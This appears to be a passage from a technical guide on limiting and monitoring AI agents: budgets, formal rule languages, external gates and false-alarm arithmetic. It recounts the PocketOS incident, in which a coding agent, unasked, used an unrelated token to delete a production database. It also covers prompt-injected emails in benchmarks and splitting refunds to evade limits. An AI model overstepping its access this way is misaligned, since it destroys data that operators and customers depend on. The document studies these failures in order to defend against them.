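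- **Simultaneous payments.** Suppose two copies of the agent share the budget and both read a running total of 4,800 euros. Each concludes that it may pay 200, and the total reaches 5,200. The payment system has to reserve the amount before it lets the next check run.

The restart rule matters most when nobody is monitoring the agents. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) recounts a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team found out from a $47,000 bill. If the spending was even, it came to about $178 an hour, and a $500 budget would have ended the loop within three hours.

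The formula also leaves out several kinds of harm. For example, the agent can evade a limit by splitting payments. An employee should handle a 600-euro refund for a bicycle, but three refunds of 200 euros satisfy every row of the table if the parcel is on record. The daily budget still holds, so the worst loss is unchanged, but the employee never sees the case. The shop can close most of this gap by applying the 200-euro limit to the sum of all refunds on an order, although a customer could still get around it by placing three orders for 200 euros each.

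The formula counts only losses from the refund tool. If the shop later lets the agent send vouchers or replacement goods, those losses add to the total unless they share the same budget. The formula also leaves out any harm from wrongly refusing a refund.

Leaked data also counts as zero in a euro budget. A leak can combine two permitted actions, as in the previous section, so a limit on leaks has to refer to sequences of actions, which a euro budget can't do. For example, Luo and Leon-Garcia regard a database read followed by an external message as a possible sign of a leak.

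### Exact notations for limits

Researchers have proposed several notations in which a limit has one exact meaning. They differ mainly in what they can express.

Ye and Tan concentrate on budgets. Their contract has seven parts, *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ), which stand for the accepted inputs, the required outputs, the agent's skills (including its tools), its resource budgets, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions for termination. For every resource *i*, such as money or tool calls, the amount used by time *t* must stay within the budget:

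*c*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *b*ᵢ

For the shop, *c*ᵢ(*t*) is the sum of refunds so far and *b*ᵢ is 5,000 euros. An active contract ends in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. If an agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must not total more than its own.

This notation contains the kind of error it should prevent. The constraint allows an agent to use its entire budget, but the contract counts as violated once *c*ᵢ ≥ *b*ᵢ. A refund that brings the total to exactly 5,000 euros therefore satisfies the constraint but violates the contract. The shop has to decide whether to allow that refund, because the software will apply whichever symbol the programmer typed.

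Budgets also differ in when software can check them. The amount of a refund is set before it is paid, so the payment system can refuse any refund that would exceed the budget. Software can get the total number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) used in a call to a language model only after the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it. A computation budget therefore needs a margin at least as large as the largest single call.

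A budget can't express that one action must come before another, and neither can some rule languages. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services that evaluates each request without a record of earlier ones. To enforce an order of actions, the surrounding software has to keep the history and supply it to Cedar.

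Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a language called Agent-C for this purpose. It has five basic forms. `Before` and `After` require one call to precede or follow another, `Seq` requires two calls to occur in sequence, `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call. In this language, the shop's rule on identifying the customer looks like this:

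```
before(
  issue_refund(order_id=o), True,
  f:find_customer(email=.*),
  output(f) != "not found" &&
  state(order_owner(o)) == output(f)
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the call the rule restricts, and `True` means the rule applies to every such call. The next line names the call that must already have happened, with any email address. The last two lines require that this earlier call found a customer and that the same customer owns the order. Without the final line, an agent could identify one customer and refund another's order.

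The word `state` marks a fact that the software looks up in the shop's systems at that moment. The rule can use only facts that the tools' builders have provided a lookup for. Agent-C's forms refer to the order of calls but not to clock time, so the limit of 60 refunds an hour would need a lookup that returns the number of recent refunds.

`After` rules are harder to enforce because a later action might still satisfy them. If the shop requires a receipt after every refund, an agent that has issued a refund but no receipt has not yet broken the rule. Agent-C therefore checks whether any continuation could still comply, and checks for unfinished obligations when the agent tries to end the session.

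Kamath and colleagues prove that their system lets through only calls that comply with the specification. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data between the check and the call. A shop doesn't satisfy this assumption if its employees also issue refunds. An employee could refund an order after the agent checks it but before the agent pays, and the customer would get the money twice. To prevent this, the payment system has to check again, at the moment it pays, that the order hasn't already been refunded.

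Luo and Leon-Garcia describe the whole specification at once. They call it a behavioural envelope and define it over traces, where a trace is the record of everything an application does in one run. For a specification *S*, the envelope is the set of permitted traces:

*E*_S = {τ : Permitted_S(τ) = 1}

Because the definition covers complete runs, it can exclude a combination of actions that are each harmless alone. In practice, developers write the envelope as a text file that lists each agent's tools, the agents it may delegate to, its budgets and the points at which a person must approve. In one example, the whole application may spend up to $1.00 and run for up to 180 seconds, and a person must approve every note before an agent writes it. An agent may propose changes to the running application within the declared bounds, but it can't change the envelope, because that requires separate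 authorisation.

Like the permission-based envelopes in the previous section, this one includes no failure rate, so an agent can stay inside it and still often refund the wrong customers.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* adds probabilities and borrows an engineering tool, the assume-guarantee contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee that applies only when the assumption holds. The shop might guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the customer paid, assuming the order database is correct.

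The paper proposes a chain of three such contracts, in which each contract's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. The first covers whether the agent's plan matches the user's intent and the policy, the second whether the agent may act under current conditions, and the third whether its actions stay safe during execution. The second contract also sets the agent's level of autonomy, its permitted tools and the longest it may run before a checkpoint. When conditions get worse, it tightens these limits or brings the system to a "minimal risk condition", the paper's term for a safe state.

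If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three hold together with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if their failures are related. Three guarantees of 99% therefore give a combined guarantee of 97%, which is low for payments. If these figures applied to each refund, an agent issuing 60 refunds an hour could get nearly two wrong every hour and still meet the guarantee.

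The paper leaves open how to obtain the probabilities. Each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply, and a new model requires new estimates. It is also unclear how much of a guarantee still holds when conditions drift slightly outside the assumption. The scheme covers only single agents and cannot certify the messages that agents send each other. The first contract needs the organisation's intentions and policies in a form that software can check, and the paper lists producing that form automatically as an unsolved problem.

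### Translating a policy into rules

Most organisations already have policies in ordinary prose, and converting them by hand is slow. Mondl and colleagues start from a policy of 88 rules for agents that work with medical records. Earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 of them. Language models are much faster. In *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules through a computer's operating system, a coding agent converted 607 policies in 34 minutes. All the resulting rules compiled, meaning the software accepted them as well formed, and only two needed a second attempt.

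A rule that compiles can still be wrong. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that all 714 of a model's translations compiled, but only 44.5% exactly matched the correct version. Forcing the model to follow the rule language's grammar barely changed the exact-match rate, which was 44.1% without it. Exact matching is a strict test, and some of the mismatches may be harmless. But errors also arose after translation, when one way of exporting the rules to the enforcement software gave users more access than the policy stated for 98 of 715 permissions.

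Yu and colleagues had a model extract candidate rules from the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, then used a program to check whether each rule could work at all. The program found defects in 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail ones. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have begun. A stronger model produced 91 airline candidates, six of which relied on information that the relevant tool doesn't receive, and one of its finished rules would have blocked all 14 of the airline's tools.

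Such defects are relatively easy to find because they stop the rule from working. A rule that works but has the wrong meaning is more dangerous. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that, in runs that had ended well, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests.

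Replaying successful runs can expose a rule that blocks too much, but not one that is missing. The retailer's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but the compiled set had no rule for this. The rules that Yu and colleagues had written by hand to measure violations only partly covered this clause and another about exchanging an item for itself. Adding the two missing rules raised the measured violation rate with the gate in place from 3.3% to 6.9%.

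Kamath and colleagues' rule for the refund clause accepts a payment method that matches the one on the order or has "gift_card" in its name. The policy requires a gift card to be one already in the customer's account, but the name check alone would also accept someone else's. The refund tool might reject such a card, but anyone relying on the rule should check whether it does.

*FormalRx* (2026) warns that if a model translates the finished rule back into prose for comparison with the policy, this second translation can hide an error made in the first. For example, the telecoms rule might come back as "check for overdue bills before sending payment requests", which looks right even if the rule is wrong.

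Testing the rules on a benchmark is better. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C specifications for the retail tasks, and the agent complied with policy and completed tasks exactly as often as with the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but the model's specifications contained extra checks, and equal scores on one set of tasks don't make two specifications equivalent.

In the medical test, the translated rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with basic tools tried to change a record during ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues present their high block rates as evidence that the rules cover more of the policy. The agents may have broken a rule every time, since two of the most common reasons for blocking were that they hadn't asked for confirmation and that they hadn't restated the patient's details. But a hospital that combined these rules with this agent would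 get no records updated. Mondl and colleagues also warn that developers switch off protection that is too restrictive.

An organization that uses a model to draft its rules should therefore match every sentence of the policy to a rule or mark the sentence as uncovered, and test each rule on requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. The guarantee of Palumbo and colleagues, like others of its kind, assumes that the policy given to the software states what its owner intended, which only the owner can confirm.

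### Whether "reasonable" can be specified

Some policies contain no number to convert. Suppose the shop's handbook allows "reasonable" compensation when a delivery is late. There is a serious argument that software can never check this limit:

1. A checkable rule uses a fixed list of facts and gives the same answer whenever those facts are the same.
2. Almost any fact can affect what is reasonable. A wedding dress that arrives the day after the wedding deserves more than a late pair of socks.
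3. For any fixed list, there can therefore be two cases that agree on every listed fact, though the same payment is reasonable in only one of them.
4. No such rule captures what "reasonable" means, so software can't check the limit.

Researchers who translate language into logic accept much of this. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) says that a phrase doesn't always correspond to a single formal concept, and *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) says that context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

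The argument fails at its last step, because the shop only needs a set of cases in which it is willing to let the agent pay, not a rule that captures the whole meaning. For example, the agent may refund the delivery charge if the parcel was at least three days late and the customer has had no such refund in the past six months. Every other request, including the one about the wedding dress, goes to an employee.

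This rule checks whether a parcel was late and no longer checks whether the payment is reasonable, and the shop should be open about that. Someone with the authority to decide has chosen to treat these payments as reasonable, although a few won't be, for example when the parcel was late because the customer gave the wrong address. The shop accepts those errors because each one costs only a delivery charge. For decisions where a single error is intolerable, the list of pre-approved cases may be empty, in which case a rule like this can't replace a judgement about what is reasonable.

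Words that seem precise require the same kind of decision. The simulated airline's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Yu and colleagues found that an agent without their gate violated the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8% if one "yes" covers a batch of changes that the agent has announced. They think the wording favours the stricter reading. Only the airline can choose between the readings, not the person or machine translating its policy, and until it does, the agent's violation rate has no single value.

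The alternative to a fixed list is to have a language model judge each case. Luo and Leon-Garcia's design allows this, but they describe such checks as probabilistic and list how to specify limits that need contextual judgement as an open question. Yu and colleagues compared their rule-based checker with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, on 159 tool calls, a sample they had weighted towards violations. The two disagreed on 77. In 30 of these the model was wrong about facts established in the transcript, such as whether a booking was less than 24 hours old, and in three the checker was wrong. Another 43 were disagreements about how to interpret the policy, and one remained unresolved. Newer models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but greater ability doesn't resolve disagreements about what the policy means.

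The shop can still use such a judge if it limits the harm the judge's errors can do. The judge may send a request to an employee when the request seems unreasonable, but it may not approve a payment that the fixed rules would refuse. Employees then have more cases to read if the judge is too suspicious, but even if it is too lenient, the agent can't pay more than 200 euros at a time or 5,000 euros in a day.

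## Enforcing limits and bringing an agent to a safe state

A limit of 200 euros per refund is a soft limit if it appears only in the agent's instructions, and a hard limit if the payment system enforces it. The two are easy to confuse because they look the same in a policy document and usually produce the same behaviour.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live data. Retellings disagree, so it is best to rely on accounts from the two companies involved. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* while the data was still missing. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted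 the database.

1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets software give Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
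4. It sent Railway a single request to delete a volume that turned out to hold the production data. Railway's software carried out the request at once. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.
5. The volume's backups disappeared too. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers arriving and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.
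6. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back.

The accounts differ on the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, writes that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

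The ban on destructive actions existed only as an instruction. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Crane found this consistent with Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. An explanation that a model generates afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. But the quoted rule covers only commands to git, a program for tracking versions of code, so an agent could have obeyed it to the letter and still deleted the storage volume.

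The token's permissions made the loss possible. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token restricted to the production environment could presumably still have deleted the production volume, although Crane only needed the token to manage domains.

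Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but only if it was made in the dashboard and not through the API, the interface for software. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee confirmed this restriction in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the undo period to the API.

Agents at other organisations have caused similar losses since. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, which was only partly restored from backups. Fadilpašić (2026) describes in *'I broke something'* a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

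### The argument for limits outside the model

Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent calls. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Models follow instructions most of the time, but not always.
2. Agents take so many actions that even a rare lapse becomes likely over time.
3. Some losses are intolerable even if they are rare.
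4. A gate outside the model, meaning a check that every action must pass, does not depend on the model's compliance.
5. An organisation should therefore use such a gate for any limit that guards against an intolerable loss.

Good evidence supports the first step. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the company's policy in its instructions and complied with it in 93% of simulated retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks. In one case, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card, and the model attempted this even though the policy forbade it. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a token budget stated in the prompt when the budget was tight.

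Newer models lapse less often, but an agent's workload can make up for that. Suppose a model breaks an important instruction in only one task out of 10,000, and a company runs 100 tasks a day. Over a year of 36,500 tasks, the probability of at least one lapse is

1 − 0.9999^36,500 ≈ 97%

Most lapses will do little harm, and an instruction is enough for something like the tone of a message. The argument applies only where a single lapse could do more harm than the organisation can bear.

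The fourth step holds only if the gate works and the agent has no way around it. Railway offers agents approved tools with their own safeguards, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API from the command line. A gate on the approved tools would never have received the request.

A gate checks actions without interpreting what they mean. A request to delete a staging volume differs from a request to delete a production volume only in its identifier. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* argues more generally that any single layer of enforcement leaves something unchecked. This is a good reason not to expect a gate to make an agent competent. But Railway's software could have protected the production data without interpreting the agent's intentions, by looking up the volume's environment and refusing the request.

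Some changes do require interpretation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that assesses changes to cloud infrastructure before they take effect. The gate enforces its procedure strictly, but according to the paper, its assessment of what a change means remains probabilistic.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. The PocketOS agent read a file and sent a web request, both of which are routine for coding agents. Rules about sequences can block only the combinations that somebody has foreseen, and probably nobody at PocketOS had foreseen this one. Removing something the harm depends on is more dependable. If the file had not contained a powerful token, the same two steps would have done no damage.

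Tight gates also tempt staff to grant broad permissions, because every refusal delays someone's work and a broad token ends the refusals. Abdelwahab gives a similar account of PocketOS's token, in which the easiest path through Railway's process produced more access than the work required. Better gate software cannot fully solve this, because people set the permissions. An organisation can make narrow permissions the default, count how often the gate refuses legitimate work (as it would count a monitor's false alarms), and have someone other than the blocked employee decide on wider access. Without these measures, a strict gate may protect the organisation less than a moderate one that staff leave in place.

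### Mechanisms for enforcing a limit

The PocketOS case is a rough test of the available mechanisms. The most direct one checks each proposed tool call against the rules before it runs. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, but they didn't stop this deletion. A check in the harness would have had to detect the deletion inside the text of a web request. Railway's own software was a better place for the check because it could identify both the operation and the volume.

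Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It works even against actions nobody foresaw. If the token the PocketOS agent used had only been able to change domains, the deletion request would have returned an error. But the organisation also has to remove credentials it never meant the agent to have, such as this token, which nobody had given to the agent.

Budgets are better suited to harm that accumulates. A cap of 20 deletions a minute would have limited the loss of 48,000 files in 100 seconds to a few dozen. A budget would not have helped PocketOS, where a single deletion caused the damage. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents. All eight could cap the number of iterations and the running time, but none offered the cost budgets in Ye and Tan's own contracts.

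Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would slow down a person but not an agent, which can type the name too. Email confirmation works only if the agent cannot access the inbox.

Rollback reverses an action after it has happened. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab describes how Railway's software schedules a volume for deletion and removes it only after a delay. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, so somebody has to notice it over the weekend. Backups are a second way to recover the data, as long as the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the backups.

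Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. Shutting an agent down prevents further actions but doesn't recall a request that another system has already accepted. Jin and colleagues therefore list cancellation for irreversible actions only "where supported".

### Experiments with gates

Researchers have measured how much harm and how much useful work such gates block. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, presents a language for rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user first. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

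The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. The agent wrote a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% appears to be 333 out of 364, which leaves out two categories in which the agent had not written the requested flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

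Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that controls a robot arm. Without the rules, it completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, such as pouring water onto a laptop, in a single category. With the rules it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds, not counting any time spent waiting for a person, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every traffic violation.

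The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are only weak evidence of how well such rules handle risks nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1, an older model, wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. One of o1's rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

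Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, concentrate on least privilege. A language model reads the user's task and drafts a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary software blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new list. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the software accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

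so that permissions can shrink without approval but cannot grow. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that drafts the policy, sending email to the stranger is a new permission and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such hidden instructions, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the agent's success on its tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests assumed a careless user who approves every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

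Progent does not cover harmful text or harm that an agent can do with the permissions its task requires, such as choosing an attacker's product from several valid options. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies.

Agent-C, the rule language from the previous section, rejects a forbidden call and has the model generate another. Kamath and colleagues tested it on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They also tested it on 17 adversarial tasks in each setting, in which a simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids.

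| Test | Harm or violations, without → with the gate | Tasks completed, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot arm | Up to 78.6% of hazardous tasks → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% of attacks → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Agent-C, retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% of tasks → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Agent-C, airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% of tasks → 0% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
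| Agent-C, adversarial retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% of tasks → 0% | Not applicable |

Surprisingly, the agent completed more tasks with Agent-C than without it, perhaps partly because Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy. The absence of violations is less surprising, since Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the encoded rules. Agent-C also slowed the agent down. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 without restrictions.

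Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, using three Qwen3 models, and found that agents under its rules complied in 65% to 86% of ordinary tasks. They are a rival team and wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, but their comparison suggests that results from one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

None of these experiments tests an agent that comes across a powerful credential during routine work, as happened at PocketOS. They also measure blocked actions and completed tasks, but not the state of a job that a gate stops partway through.

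### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers have long had to deal with controllers too complex to verify. One solution is run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when the complex one is about to cause an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered the student over the radio to recover, without effect. Then an automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

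A primary controller (a pilot, an autopilot or a neural network) proposes a command, and a monitor passes it on unchanged if it is safe. If it is not, a backup controller replaces or modifies it. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they can update the primary controller without repeating that work. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) accepts this arrangement as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for physical systems that use machine learning, because testing cannot cover everything those systems will encounter.

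The monitor has to act before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest possible braking, the car is within its limits as long as *d* > 0, but it is safe only if

*d* > *v*² / 2*a*

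A car at that speed needs about 125 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The safe region therefore depends on the backup, and better brakes enlarge it. Being able to undo an agent's actions has a similar effect on the agent's safe region. Before Railway changed its API, PocketOS could not reverse the deletion itself once the agent had sent the request. With the new delay, it would have had 48 hours to do so.

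*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers it an open question how to adapt this approach to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. Choosing a safe state is also difficult because no single action is right for every agent, whereas an aircraft diving towards the ground should level its wings and climb whatever its mission.

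Sometimes an agent can safely do nothing. The refund agent can stop because an unpaid refund can wait until morning. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses equipment faults and, when data is missing or contradictory, takes no action, gives a short explanation and calls a person. But an agent that is halfway through changing something may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. A backup controller that could recover any office task from any point would have to understand the tasks about as well as the agent does, which would make it too complex to trust.

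### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an online shop has an agent move a million customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies the records in batches and deletes each batch from the old database after copying it. When it has moved 600,000 records, a monitor detects that it has been corrupting some of the addresses and stops it. The shop now has several options, all of them bad:

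- If it leaves everything as it is, the website still reads the old database, and 600,000 customers cannot log in.
- If it switches the website to the new database, the other 400,000 cannot log in, and some addresses are wrong.
- If it restores last night's backup, it loses every change that customers have made today.
- If it lets the agent finish, it relies on the agent that has just been corrupting addresses.

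The shop can avoid this by creating a safe state for each stage before the agent starts. First, the agent gets read-only access to the old database and copies the records while the website keeps using it. Ordinary software carries over any changes that customers make in the meantime and compares the two databases. If something goes wrong at this stage, a short script can revoke the agent's credentials and discard the new database without customers noticing.

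An employee then approves the switch. For the next week, the website writes every change to both databases, so the old one stays complete and switching back to it is now the way to reach a safe state. An employee deletes the old database only after that week. The backup controller can be simple because it only has to change which database the website uses, not repair the agent's work.

This plan requires twice the storage and takes a week longer. For a small migration within one database, the shop can often use a transaction instead, which makes the database apply either all of the changes or none. Neither method can reverse effects outside the databases, so if the agent is meant to email each customer as it copies their record, the shop should hold the emails until the old database is gone.

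## Detecting that an agent has left its limits

In the migration example, the agent had moved 600,000 records before the monitor detected the corrupted addresses. If the monitor had detected them in the first batch, an employee could have repaired that batch by hand. A safe state helps only if something triggers the move to it in time. A runtime monitor is software that does this by tracking an agent while it works and reporting or reacting when the agent approaches or breaks a limit.

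### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can use four kinds of evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Evidence | Example from the refund agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent requests a refund of 180 euros | Whether the payment went through |
| Results | The payment system returns an error | A payment that went through before the error |
| System state | The order shows two refunds | Why the agent paid twice |
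| Stated reasoning | The agent writes that the parcel was lost | Whatever the model leaves out or gets wrong |

The result an agent receives may not match the state of the system. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a study of agents that change databases, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) note that a reply can time out after the database has already saved the change. If an agent issuing a refund treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, it pays the customer twice. A monitor can detect both refunds by reading the order itself, but it will record only one if it counts successful replies.

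An agent's stated reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent may write that it will look for another credential, then do so several steps later. But this reasoning is the model's own account, so a monitor shouldn't rely on it for anything it can check elsewhere.

### Broken, approached and missing limits

A broken limit is the easiest case, since software can compare each refund with the 200-euro cap and raise an alarm.

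A warning that an agent is nearing a limit should come early enough for someone to act. At the refund agent's top rate of 200 euros a minute, a warning at 4,000 euros leaves an employee five minutes before the 5,000-euro budget runs out. An employee who needs 15 minutes has to get the warning at 2,000 euros, but the agent may well pay out that much on an ordinary day, in which case the shop would get a warning every day. The speed of payment is a better trigger. For example, ten refunds of 200 euros in ten minutes are rare in normal business and leave 3,000 euros of the budget.

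The hardest case to detect is a missing limit that everyone assumes is in place. Suppose an administrator removed the payment system's 200-euro cap during an update and forgot to restore it. A monitor that counts refused payments would show zero, just as it would if the cap were working and the agent never requested more than 200 euros. A weekly test on a dummy account, like the one for the freeze, would reveal the fault if it attempted a refund of 201 euros. A monitor could also check for completed refunds above 200 euros, even though the cap should make them impossible.

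### Stakes, reversibility and the time to react

It is impractical to monitor every action equally closely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report by researchers from universities, companies and civil society, covers automated monitoring that tracks an agent as it works and either halts it or alerts a person. According to the report, the need for this monitoring depends on the stakes of an action, how easily it can be reversed, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. Handling sensitive financial data counts as high stakes and scheduling as low. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible.

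The shop could apply the first two factors like this:

| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply for an employee to send | Low | Yes | Log the draft and review a weekly sample |
| Send a delivery update | Low | No | Check the recipient automatically before sending |
| Change a delivery address | High | Until the parcel leaves | Alert an employee at once |
| Issue a refund of 150 euros | High | No | Check before paying, and hold the payment if the check fails |

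Some actions can be reversed only until a deadline, as with the change of delivery address. If the parcel leaves at four o'clock and an employee takes 20 minutes to respond, an alert at ten to four comes too late. So the shop has to either delay the parcel automatically or check the new address before the change takes effect.

Affordances matter because an agent that chooses its own tools can combine steps that are each harmless into a harmful result. Partnership on AI therefore recommends checks before and during actions, and across several steps. A check across steps could catch the 600-euro bicycle refund that the agent splits into three. Partnership on AI also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm the people who operate them.

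### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that seems accurate can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and leave their operating envelope in 10 of them. The monitor catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,990 runs, or about 200.

9 real alarms + 200 false alarms = 209 alarms

9 / 209 ≈ 4.3%

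Roughly one alarm in 23 is real. At five minutes each, a day's alarms take 1,045 minutes to review, or more than 17 hours. If one person can do six hours of careful review a day, the company needs three reviewers on duty every day, including weekends. If each reviewer works five days a week, that requires a team of at least five, not counting holiday cover.

The company also has to decide when they work. If all three work office hours, an evening alarm waits until morning, and that wait counts towards the response time in the worst-loss formula. The company could instead pause each flagged run until someone reviews it, which protects the company overnight but holds up about 200 harmless runs a day.

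Raising the alarm threshold reduces the workload but misses more failures. The middle and high settings below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Failures caught, out of 10 | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 2% | 209 | 1 in 23 | 17.4 hours |
| Middle | 8 | 0.5% | 58 | 1 in 7 | 4.8 hours |
| High | 6 | 0.1% | 16 | 3 in 8 | 1.3 hours |

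Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches two more failures for 3.5 hours of review. If an hour costs 40 euros, that is 70 euros per failure, which is worth paying to stop a wrong refund of 200 euros. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more failure and costs about 500 euros, which is too much to stop the same refund but worth paying to stop a leak of the customer database. A company should therefore set separate thresholds for different actions instead of one for the whole agent.

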